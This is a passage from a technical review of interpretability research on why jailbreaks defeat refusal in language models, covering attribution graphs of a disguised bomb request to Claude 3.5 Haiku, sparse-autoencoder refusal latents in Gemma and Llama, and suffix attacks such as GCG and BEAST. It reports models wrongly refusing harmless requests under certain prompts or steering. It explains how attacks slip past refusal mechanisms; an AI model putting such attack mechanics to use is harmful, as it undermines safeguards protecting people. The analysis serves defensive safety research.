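Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the latents that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Anthropic trained it on a mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data probably helped it learn refusal latents, because Lindsey and colleagues found very few of them in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data.

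### How to read an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one output word on one prompt. The researchers run the model, record which tokens its attention heads attend to, and hold those patterns fixed. They replace the MLPs with a transcoder and add back whatever it fails to reconstruct, so the modified model gives exactly the original output. With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear.

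The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely next words. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A_st = a_s w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into t add up to its value before the threshold. To take invented numbers, edges of 4, 2 and −1 give a value of 5, and t is active if its threshold is lower than that. A reader starts at the output word and works backwards through the largest edges.

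The graph is only a hypothesis about the model, since the transcoder might compute the same outputs differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one latent influences another in the graph with how much the second changes when the first is removed, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. To test a particular claim, the researchers change the latents in the original model and see what it writes.

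### While the word is hidden

In the graph for the plain request, the word "bomb" activates latents for bombs and weapons. These latents and the word "make" together activate latents for making a bomb. Those feed latents for dangerous weapon requests, which feed more general latents for harmful requests and refusal. The refusal latents raise the probability of "I", the word that usually begins Claude's refusals.

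The disguised request activates a different set of latents. Those that extract letters and form acronyms feed others that each promote a fragment of the word, and together these make the whole word the most likely output. However, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model never combined the fragments into an internal representation of the word. It garbled the end of the word about 10% of the time.

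The harm latents seem to stay inactive because nothing triggers them, not because the jailbreak suppresses them. In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, the harmful instruction was stated openly and the optimised suffix drew attention away from it. The graph alone can't rule out suppression, though, because by default it shows only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts to find latents that should have been active but weren't.

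### After the model writes the word

Once the model has written "bomb", it no longer needs to decode the hidden word. Latents for bombs and explosives are active on "bomb", as are latents for a request for instructions, but the model still goes on to comply. Latents for giving instructions, including some for recipes, produce the next word, "To". The rest of "To make a bomb" comes mostly from copying and grammar.

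Lindsey and colleagues compared this point with the plain request. Two latents that might relate to harm or refusal were active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of their peak values on the plain request. The latents for making a bomb were not yet active. The team hypothesised that the model had represented the topic and the request for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had not combined them.

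To test this, the researchers activated one of the bomb-making latents on the word "bomb", at ten times the level it reaches later in the answer. The model then refused immediately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports an 85% probability of "I" as the next word, with the harmful-request latents at about 70% of their level on the plain request. As a control, the researchers raised latents for the word "bomb" in general by up to 50 times. This brought the harmful-request latents to only about 22% of their level on the plain request, and the probability of refusal never rose above 6%.

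Because of the control, this is good evidence that the specific combination of "make" and "bomb" matters. The experiment is also closer to patching than most steering is, because it turned on a latent that the plain request activates and the jailbreak, at this point, does not. But the steering was strong. The latent later reached about 80% of its level on the plain request, so the team's setting was roughly eight times the plain-request level. A true patch would restore only the normal level, and if that were too little to produce the effect, other latents must normally help. In a case study of hallucination, Lindsey and colleagues also needed large steering strengths, which suggested that they had found only part of the mechanism.

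### Why it continues, and when it refuses

After the model had written "To make a bomb", the latents for making a bomb were active and fed the harmful-request latents, but the model refused at this point only about 5% of the time. A slight change to the disguise made refusal here very likely. One word later, about 30% of completions still turned the sentence into an evasion. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it almost always continued the list to the end of the sentence or clause.

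Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to a pressure to stay grammatical and consistent with what the model has already written. They infer it mainly from the word probabilities, not from particular latents. If they are right, the model at first fails to represent the harmful request, and later represents it but doesn't refuse. The later failure is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal.

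The model returns to refusing when it reaches the full stop. Latents for the start of a new sentence combine with harmful-request latents to promote "However". Another group of refusal latents makes "However" less likely and promotes a blunt refusal beginning with "I".

The team then set the new-sentence latents to zero. With attention patterns fixed, "However" fell from 59% to 7% and "I" rose to 81%, so the model still refused, only more directly. With attention free to change, the model went on giving instructions. The new-sentence latents therefore matter a great deal through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out. Answers without sentence breaks also tended to be longer, as this account predicts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns.

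### A similar prompt that failed

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant that spelled the word out letter by letter instead of hiding it in a phrase. The model refused it. In the graph, the latents for the word "bomb" connected directly to the harmful-request latents, whose remaining input came largely from error nodes. The graph contained no latents for making a bomb, although the researchers had expected refusal to depend on them, making this an intermediate case between the plain request and the jailbreak.

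This suggested that the verb hardly mattered, so the researchers replaced "make" with "detect". The model refused that harmless request too, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create explosives. It answered the same question when they asked it plainly or in the original disguise. The researchers speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no latent to support this. They present all of these findings as preliminary.

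Disguising the same word in two ways thus activated different latents and led to different behaviour. The bomb-making latents that a defender might monitor after reading the first graph had little to do with the second refusal.

The same update also gives a reason to be cautious about labels. One latent in the general "bomb" group appears, from its public examples, to be about making bombs. But a username containing the word "bomb" activated it at 115% of the level of its strongest public example, while a request to make a bomb activated it at 89%. The researchers labelled the latent using a broader internal dataset, so this doesn't overturn their account, but the account depends heavily on distinguishing general "bomb" latents from latents about making bombs.

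### What pruning and grouping do to the count

The published diagram of the plain refusal shows only five groups of latents, for "bomb", "make", making a bomb, harmful requests and refusal. The refusal involves more than five latents, because the researchers made the diagram by simplifying a far larger graph in stages. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

An algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps enough of them to account for a set share of that influence, 80% by default. Ameisen and colleagues varied this share for a prompt that asked for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still explains, counting deleted nodes as errors.

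| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning leaves 27 or 236 nodes for the same computation, depending on a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. But this kind of pruning wouldn't make a computation spread across many latents look as if it depended on only a few. If four latents supply 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the influence, an 80% threshold keeps two of them. If two hundred latents supply 0.5% each, it keeps 160. The number of surviving nodes is therefore some evidence of whether the computation depends on few latents or many.

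The later stages remove most of that information. For the graphs in the Haiku paper, the researchers tagged nodes of interest to keep them through an extra round of pruning. They then grouped nodes by hand into "supernodes", according to the role they judged the nodes to play on that prompt, so one box labelled "refusal" could hold three latents or a hundred. When Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, they found several dozen latents that consistently influenced refusals, which fell loosely into several clusters of meaning. That count indicates the size of Claude's refusal machinery much better than the diagram does.

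It still makes sense to group latents. Large dictionaries split concepts, so counting every narrow latent separately would exaggerate how complicated the mechanism is. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve.

The cross-layer design also shortens the apparent chain of causes. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. When a model strengthens a concept over several layers, a cross-layer latent can represent that as one step. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may misdescribe what the model does.

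I think the evidence points to a few specific latents at one moment in the jailbreak, just after the model writes the word, when a single latent about making a bomb could bring refusal back. The latents that led the model there concern letters, recipes and grammar, and are only incidental to harm. Their labels fit what the model was doing, so the jailbreak can be explained without interference between unrelated concepts, though interference could still be at work in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also found that latents that never occur together in ordinary text can have strong connections, and an unusual prompt might activate such latents together.

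Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building attribution graphs on open models, so researchers can now trace many more jailbreaks. Other groups have studied these models' refusal and harm latents with SAEs. Many of the graphs will probably be unreadable, since Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. A jailbreak that worked through hundreds of small, unrelated changes would be hard to group and label, so it would probably be among the failures.

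## Refusal and harm latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 under jailbreaks

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured small sets of latents across many harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's attribution graph follows a single conversation in detail. They studied the chat versions of the open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that jailbreaks work by suppressing specific latents related to refusal. That would support the view that the latents involved are "few and specific". The suppression they measured looks real, but they examined only latents they had chosen for their connection to refusal, so they had little chance of finding any others.

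### Choosing the latents

Yeo and colleagues used the residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which were trained on base models. To test how well these transfer to chat models, they trained some of the Gemma SAEs further on chat data. The refusal direction reconstructed by these SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.86 for the unmodified SAEs.

They computed the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, then kept the ten latents in each layer whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with it. Across Llama's 32 layers, this leaves 320 candidates out of roughly a million latents.

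They then ranked the candidates by attribution patching, a cheap approximation to activation patching. Starting from a request the model refuses, they measured how far a patch moves the output towards compliance by

m = P(first word of a compliant answer) − P("I"),

since refusals usually begin with "I". Patching every latent would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient of m:

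effect of latent i ≈ (∂m/∂z_i) (z_i′ − z_i).

Here z_i is the latent's activation on the refused request and z_i′ is the replacement value. To use invented numbers, if a latent falls from 4 to 1 and m rises by 0.1 for each unit it loses, the estimated effect is 0.3 in favour of complying. This linear estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large, so the researchers averaged the gradient over several points between the two values. They kept the 20 latents with the largest estimated effects.

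The replacement values normally come from a similar harmless prompt, which has to be about the same length as the harmful one. To avoid this constraint, Yeo and colleagues took the values from the same harmful request with the refusal direction erased. The selection therefore uses the refusal direction twice. A latent became a candidate only if its decoder vector was close to that direction, and its score was zero unless erasing the direction changed its activation.

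The researchers also tried attribution patching without the cosine filter, and it often picked latents they considered irrelevant. In Gemma, many of these concerned creativity or programming syntax. The interference hypothesis predicts unrelated labels like these, so the result may be relevant to it. The researchers instead attribute the result to the score, which depends on a single word of output and so picks up whatever separates "I" from the alternative. They have some evidence for this, because changing the latents chosen without the filter affected the models' full answers much less than changing those chosen with it.

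To check that the filtered latents affect refusal, the researchers pushed the latents' activations below zero and gave the models 100 harmful requests from each of three collections. Both models complied much more often, according to the classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections. They rejected Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, because it often flagged repetitive nonsense as unsafe. Setting the same latents high made the models refuse harmless instructions.

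These tests show that the latents can control refusal, but their design favours that result. An SAE latent's activation is never naturally negative, so forcing it below zero does more than turn the latent off. The researchers also chose the latents using the same requests they tested on, because they wanted to understand refusal on those requests, not to show that the latents generalise.

### Seven shared latents in Gemma and ten in Llama

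Yeo and colleagues then took seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, including fraud, physical harm and adult content, and found the 20 most important latents for each. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven lists. They call the shared ones refusal latents and the rest harm latents. By chance, seven lists of 20 drawn from Llama's 320 candidates would almost never have a latent in common.

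The names "refusal latent" and "harm latent" are less secure than the counts. A latent counts as a refusal latent if it appears in every category, whatever its label. A latent for danger in general, like the one Anthropic found behind Claude's refusal of a drug request, would probably meet that criterion too. Some of the harm latents appeared in several categories and had broad labels such as "violence" or "consequences". Both groups also align with the refusal direction to a similar degree. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.23 for refusal latents and 0.19 for harm latents, compared with around 0.02 for two random directions.

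The interventions are better evidence for the latents' names. Turning down the shared latents increased compliance more than turning down a category's own harm latents, even on requests from that category. In Llama, turning down the harm latents alone did little. Several of the shared latents also have labels about caution or approval, which is consistent with a role in refusal.

If the names are right, the harm latents should feed the refusal latents. The researchers tested this by turning down the harm latents and measuring the refusal latents at the template tokens that end the prompt, where they are most active. They used

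suppression = (A_before − A_after) / A_before,

where A is the activation of the refusal latents. The refusal latents lost about half their activation, with suppression of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. The probability of "I" fell by 0.71 and 0.37 respectively. As a control, the researchers turned down a random set of latents 100 times larger, which gave suppression of 0.05 in Gemma and 0.19 in Llama.

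This is good evidence for a chain from harm to refusal, much like the one in the graph of Claude's plain refusal. But in the Llama control, disturbing many arbitrary latents removed about a fifth of the refusal latents' activation, so changes unrelated to harm can apparently suppress them too. The disturbance was artificial, and a prompt might never produce anything like it.

### Rephrased requests

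For jailbreaks, Yeo and colleagues began with rewriter attacks from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that includes harmful requests reworded to look harmless. About 70% of these succeeded on each model. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each attack into a plain version whose harm was obvious. Gemma refused only 38% of the plain versions and Llama 42%, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose plain version the model refused. They then measured how far each group of latents' activation fell from the plain version to the attack, as a share of its activation on the plain version.

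| Latents | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama, refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama, harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the refusal latents fell about four times as far in successful attacks as in failed ones. The failed attacks, a useful control because they also reword a harmful request, left these latents mostly intact. The size of the fall varied a lot between prompts, from 0.45 to 0.95 in four successful attacks that the researchers print as examples. The difference between successful and failed attacks was still consistent enough for the researchers to build a jailbreak detector on the refusal latents.

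It is less clear what this result shows about how the attacks work. The researchers chose these latents for their power to control refusal, then compared requests the model refused with requests it answered, so the latents almost had to be less active when the model answered. The result does suggest that the attacks take effect at or before the refusal latents, because attacks that acted only on later parts of the network would have left these latents active. But the researchers only measured the latents and did not restore their activity on the jailbroken prompts to see whether the model would refuse again.

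The plain versions may also exaggerate the fall. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the harm unmistakable, and in the printed examples it did so partly by adding words such as "illegally" and "dangerous". A plain version may therefore activate harm and refusal latents more strongly than the request an attacker would have started with. GPT-4o reworded the failed attacks in the same way, so the added words can't easily explain the gap between successes and failures, but they make the absolute figures hard to interpret.

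The analysis excludes about 60% of the plain versions because the model didn't refuse them. That is reasonable, since an attack can't suppress a refusal that wouldn't have happened anyway. But the figures cover less than half of the material, perhaps the part where the refusal latents are strongest before the attack.

In Gemma, the harm latents lost half their activation in successful attacks and almost a third even in failed ones, whereas in Llama they barely changed. The large differences came mainly from the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that harm latents respond to particular words, which the rewording removes.

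### Suffixes made of ordinary words

Yeo and colleagues tried GCG, the gradient-guided search that Zou and colleagues introduced, but found it ineffective on both models. Instead, they used AdvSuffixes, a collection of readable suffixes with framing words such as "fictional" or "satirical".

In Gemma, the full suffixes, just a few ordinary words, suppressed the refusal latents by 0.72, compared with 0.50 when the harm latents were turned down directly with no suffix. In Llama, the suffixes had the smaller effect, at 0.35 compared with 0.49.

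They also added one suffix to a request token by token and tracked the refusal latents. In this Gemma example, the word "fictional" sharply increased suppression, and after that, turning down the harm latents made little further difference. The researchers take this to mean that the word acts on refusal much as the harm latents do. A simpler explanation may be that the refusal latents had already lost most of their activation, so it could not fall much further. The most suppressive tokens in Llama were noisier and harder to interpret.

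The Llama result is weaker. Its suppression of 0.35 is less than twice the 0.19 that came from disturbing random latents. Arditi and colleagues compared their optimised suffix with a random one of the same length, but this experiment has no such control, so some of the suppression may come from adding any text after the request. The experiment also reports no success rate, so its figures may mix successful and failed attacks. It used readable framing words, which one would most expect to act through meaningful latents, so it leaves open how unreadable suffixes work.

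### What the selection leaves out

Each latent contributes c_i = Δz_i (r·d_i) to the change along the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues kept the latents closest to that direction, for which r·d_i is large, but interference would act through the many latents for which it is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak lowers refusal by 10 units, of which 4 come from refusal latents and 6 from two hundred unrelated latents contributing 0.03 each. The experiments would detect the fall in the refusal latents but miss the other 6 units.

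The filter also excludes latents whose decoder vectors point away from refusal, because it selects the highest cosine similarities. A latent for an obliging character, for example, could be excluded this way even if its activation rose steeply during a jailbreak.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) objects to earlier work on different grounds, arguing that methods that select latents active on a prompt can miss safety latents that a jailbreak has suppressed. This objection seems to apply less here, because the researchers found their refusal latents on plain harmful requests, where those latents are active, and so could see their activation fall under jailbreaks.

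The researchers chose the limit of 20 latents, so the size of the sets isn't evidence that the mechanism is small. They acknowledge that such a small set may omit latents that matter, and that a larger one would include more irrelevant ones. Seven and ten are the numbers of latents that appeared in every list of 20, not the numbers that a jailbreak changes.

There is better evidence that the refusal latents are specific. When the researchers selected latents again for the WildJailbreak requests, the new set overlapped by more than 60% with the refusal latents from the seven categories. This suggests that readable jailbreaks on quite different subjects lower the activation of many of the same latents, though the researchers used the same filter to select both sets.

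### Harm and refusal at different positions

Evidence that doesn't depend on this filter, or on SAEs at all, also supports the separation of harm from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for misjudged requests, meaning harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

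At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. The pattern reversed at the last template token. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template seem to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

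Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses either signal, which clustering can't show, with a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. After each request they added a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have had the same effect. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

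Optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal, as if the model now treated the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more alike, which fits the way Yeo and colleagues sorted their latents. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that Yeo and colleagues' harm latents often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt, whereas their own direction represents harmfulness as a general concept. This could explain why Gemma's harm latents became less active. If an attack removes the dangerous words, latents for those words will activate less even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

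The evidence on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the SAE study, conflicts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's refusal and harmfulness directions under three attacks. DAN, a persona jailbreak, lowered refusal and left harmfulness high. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both. PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered harmfulness but left refusal active. PAIR is the closest of the three to the WildJailbreak attacks, but those lowered Llama's refusal latents by 0.40 and its harm latents by only 0.10.

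The difference may come from the attacks or from the measurements. Chua and colleagues report these results at one late layer, where the two directions are furthest apart, while the SAE study drew its latents from many layers. The harmfulness direction and the harm latents also may not represent the same thing. But if the PAIR result is right, some jailbreaks succeed while the refusal direction is still active at the end of the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbreaks in general work by suppressing refusal latents.

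The harmfulness signal also returned once the model began its answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, activations on both directions were close to those of other harmful answers under DAN and PAIR, but weaker under CodeAttack. In a similar case, Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for making a bomb became active only after it had started its answer. Yeo and colleagues measured the effects of jailbreaks on the prompt, so they would have missed any latents whose activation rose during the answer.

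Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that the two directions would rise together on harmful requests and answers. Across four attacks, this cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. The fine-tuning also trained the models directly on refusals, which could account for some of the improvement, so the result doesn't establish that the gap between harm and refusal was the weakness.

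### What the refusal direction contains

The SAE study used the refusal direction as a fixed reference. Work from 2026 suggests that this direction is a mixture, which affects how to interpret the refusal latents.

The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The researchers selected latents without using those directions. They scored each latent by how often it was active on requests the model correctly refused, minus how often it was active on harmless requests the model answered. The top latents alone reconstructed the directions with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97, so a small set of latents can account for most of the refusal direction at the token just before the answer. The researchers deliberately left out harmful requests that the model had answered, so this result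 doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Many of the latents the researchers found across categories have labels about harmful content, such as illicit material or disinformation. They would still count as refusal latents under the rule that shared latents are refusal latents. Several had a harm label with prompts from one dataset and a label about the model's limitations with prompts from another, so the line between harm and refusal latents seems to depend partly on the prompts. Latents found in only one or a few categories were associated with a particular way of refusing, such as curtly saying that the model doesn't understand, or with a subject such as legal advice.

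Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two reasons for refusing in Gemma 2 9B: harmful content, and questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The corresponding directions are about 75 degrees apart. At a single layer, they switched off the 250 latents most closely associated with each direction in turn. Without the harmful-content latents, the model refused 55% of harmful requests, down from 100%, but still refused every question about itself. Without the other set, it refused 35% of questions about itself and 95% of harmful requests. Switching off random latents made no difference.

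The percentages are rough because each test used only 10 to 20 prompts. Even so, over half of the harmful-content refusals survived the loss of 250 latents, whereas Yeo and colleagues could overcome refusal by changing a handful. The interventions weren't equivalent, since Yeo and colleagues changed latents in several layers and pushed them below zero. Refusal latents also seem to be partly redundant. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that Prakash and colleagues found some that stay dormant until others are suppressed. The number of latents that is enough to control refusal can therefore differ greatly from the number that normally take part in it.

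Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model, which it already refused. It still refused, but its use of phrases about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. In another test, they raised the harmful-content latents on 50 ordinary questions, and the model refused eight of them and told one user that learning a language was potentially dangerous.

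Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar mixture when Qwen3 1.7B declines questions because it can't answer them, not because they are harmful. An SAE separated the refusal direction into latents for different styles of polite language, including apology, officialese and hedging, and one for the standard opening of a refusal. That last latent alone was enough to make a refusal opening the most likely next word on all 30 test questions. When Kazei pushed the model's activations along the refusal direction, most answers opened like refusals, but only about a third actually refused. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave the same rate of actual refusals.

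This matters for attribution patching, which ranked the latents in Gemma and Llama by their effect on the probability of "I". The ranking could favour latents that produce the opening of a refusal over latents that determine whether the model refuses. To guard against this, Yeo and colleagues checked their latents on full answers and showed that the set as a whole affects more than the first word. They didn't show this for every latent, so part of the fall they measured during jailbreaks may reflect a change in how the model was about to begin its answer.

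## Do optimised suffixes activate a common set of latents?

The suffixes that Yeo and colleagues measured consisted of ordinary, readable words. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran optimised suffixes through sparse autoencoders for three open models and compared the latents that each suffix activated most. They concluded that the attacks converge on a shared set of latents, and that this explains why a suffix found on one model can work on another. If so, a defender could monitor those latents whatever the suffix looked like. But a control in their appendix undermines this conclusion, because random strings resemble one another in the latents they activate about as much as the suffixes do.

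### Measuring the overlap

Saiyed and colleagues used two search methods to find suffixes. GCG, developed by Zou and colleagues, is guided by gradients. BEAST extends several candidate strings at once and keeps the most promising, using the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The sparse autoencoders covered one intermediate layer each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 16,000 latents for Gemma and 65,000 for each of the others. For every suffix, they listed the k most active latents, where k ranged from 59 to 135 depending on the attack and the model.

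To compare two lists they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Pairs of attack suffixes scored 0.36 on average across both attacks and all three dictionaries, while an attack suffix paired with a random string scored 0.09. Saiyed and colleagues infer from this fourfold difference that the search converges on "a shared sparse feature subspace" rather than producing arbitrary strings.

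They also found more overlap between suffixes from the same model family than across families, and suggest that related models have partly similar weaknesses. A more mundane explanation is that models in one family usually share a token vocabulary. Searches over the same vocabulary tend to produce similar strings, which activate similar latents.

### Random strings overlap just as much

The appendix adds the comparison that the headline leaves out, between one random string and another.

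| Attack and dictionary | k | Two suffixes | Two random strings | Suffix and random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Gemma 2 9B | 135 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GCG, Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GCG, Mistral 7B | 78 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BEAST, Gemma 2 9B | 107 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| BEAST, Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BEAST, Mistral 7B | 59 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
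| Combined | – | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

It helps to turn these indices back into numbers of latents. Two lists of k latents that share m of them contain 2k − m different latents between them, so J = m / (2k − m), which rearranges to

m = 2kJ / (1 + J).

For GCG on Gemma, k is 135, so an index of 0.38 means two suffixes share about 74 latents, and an index of 0.14 means a suffix and a random string share about 33. Two lists of 135 drawn at random from the dictionary's 16,384 latents would share about one (135 × 135 / 16,384 ≈ 1.1).

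Two optimised suffixes share 74 latents, far more than they would if latents fired at random, but two random strings also share about 74. So optimisation isn't needed to explain an overlap of that size.

The suffixes do differ from the random strings, since the overlap in latents between the two groups is much lower than the overlap within either one. This is a weaker finding, and one would expect it from almost any two kinds of text. Recipes, for example, share more latents with other recipes than with weather reports. The difference could come from whatever makes a suffix work, or simply from the suffixes having been found by a search and the random strings generated some other way. Saiyed and colleagues don't describe how they made the random strings, so it is hard to judge how closely they match the suffixes in length or tokens. In their discussion, they compare the overlap between suffixes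 only with the suffix–random overlap, not with the overlap between random strings.

Part of the overlap probably comes from latents that are active on nearly everything. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. It finds that 21 of these latents in the dictionary for one model's final layer, about a fifth of the total there, raise or lower the probability of next words beginning with a particular letter. A latent active on each token independently with probability 0.1 would appear at least once in 88% of 20-token strings, whatever their content.

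However, latents this common should appear in suffixes and random strings alike, so on Gemma they could explain at most about 33 of the 74 shared latents, which is the number a suffix shares with a random string. The other 40 or so must reflect something that suffixes have in common and random strings lack, and some may well matter for the attack. But two random strings also share about 40 latents that a typical suffix doesn't activate, and those presumably have nothing to do with jailbreaking.

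Llama is the only model in the table that shows a real sign of convergence. Two GCG suffixes share about 43 of their 79 latents, against 35 for two random strings. Two BEAST suffixes share about 52 of 83, against 36 for random strings. These differences of 8 and 16 latents are much smaller effects than the fourfold ratio suggests. On Mistral, GCG suffixes are slightly less alike than random strings, and BEAST suffixes are clearly less alike.

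### Many of the suffixes didn't work

The suffixes in this comparison also weren't all successful jailbreaks. Saiyed and colleagues attacked six unmodified models (the three above, two other sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.3 70B). On average, these models gave harmful answers 20.4% of the time to requests with a BEAST suffix and 30.9% of the time to requests with no suffix. The BEAST suffixes made harmful answers less common on four of the six models.

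Llama 3.1 8B is one of those four. Its ASR was 12.4% with a BEAST suffix and 18.8% without one, so the strongest convergence in the table is for suffixes that, on average, made attacks less successful. GCG did much better, reaching 49.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 77.3% on Gemma 2 9B. On Mistral it reached 53.2%, but plain requests already succeeded 48.6% of the time.

The missing control is therefore a comparison between suffixes that worked and suffixes that failed. GCG failed on about half of the requests to Llama, so the failed suffixes were already available. If the shared latents make the attack work, successful suffixes should have more latents in common with one another than failed ones do. If both groups overlap equally, the shared latents probably reflect the search procedure, for instance leftovers of a common starting string or words that tend to precede a compliant answer.

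Ordinary text would be another useful comparison, since two harmless questions of the same length might well share more latents than two suffixes do. Shuffled suffixes would also help because they keep the same tokens but lose the order that the search selected. Latents that fire on both suffixes and their shuffled versions could then be set aside as responding to the tokens regardless of order.

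*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) observes that some GCG suffixes generalise to unseen requests far better than others. A finer test could check whether a latent is more active in the suffixes that generalise widely, as it should be if it matters to the attack. This would be better evidence than overlap because it would relate a particular latent to how well a suffix works.

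### Nobody knows what the shared latents are

Saiyed and colleagues don't name or interpret any of the shared latents. They could concern refusal, or they could be latents for punctuation, fragments of code and half-finished words, which one would expect unreadable text to activate. The researchers also don't intervene on the latents, so the overlap only counts which latents are active across attacks. It doesn't show which latents the suffix changed relative to the plain request or which affect the answer.

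The Jaccard index is also a crude measure of convergence because it gives the most active latent on the list the same weight as the 135th and ignores which way each latent pushes the model. Two suffixes could share 70 latents that have no bearing on refusal but differ in the five that do. If they shared only those five, the index would be tiny even though the overlap would be very important.

Lists of active latents are also not very stable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts GCG to attack the autoencoder itself, searching for input changes that alter either the active latents as a group or one chosen latent. Saiyed and colleagues cite it as showing that small input changes can manipulate latents. A token that contributes nothing to the jailbreak might therefore change which latents a suffix activates.

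*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) reports that, in small safety classifiers, independently optimised suffixes converge on a few interpretable neurons. These classifiers judge text instead of answering requests.

### Does transfer need shared latents?

Suffixes transferred poorly between models in the tests by Saiyed and colleagues, although they argue that shared latents explain why suffixes transfer. When they optimised a suffix on one unmodified model and tried it on another, the median ASR was 8.75% for GCG and 15.25% for BEAST. The median for plain requests across the same six models, calculated from their per-model results, is 25.6%. These figures suggest that adding another model's suffix made harmful answers less likely, but the comparison is rough because the transfer tests may have used a different selection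 of requests.

Transfer does occur elsewhere. In benchmark results that Arditi and colleagues reproduce, a version of GCG designed for transfer raised the attack success rate on Qwen 72B from 8.5% to 36.6%. A larger study offers an explanation for transfer that doesn't involve latents.

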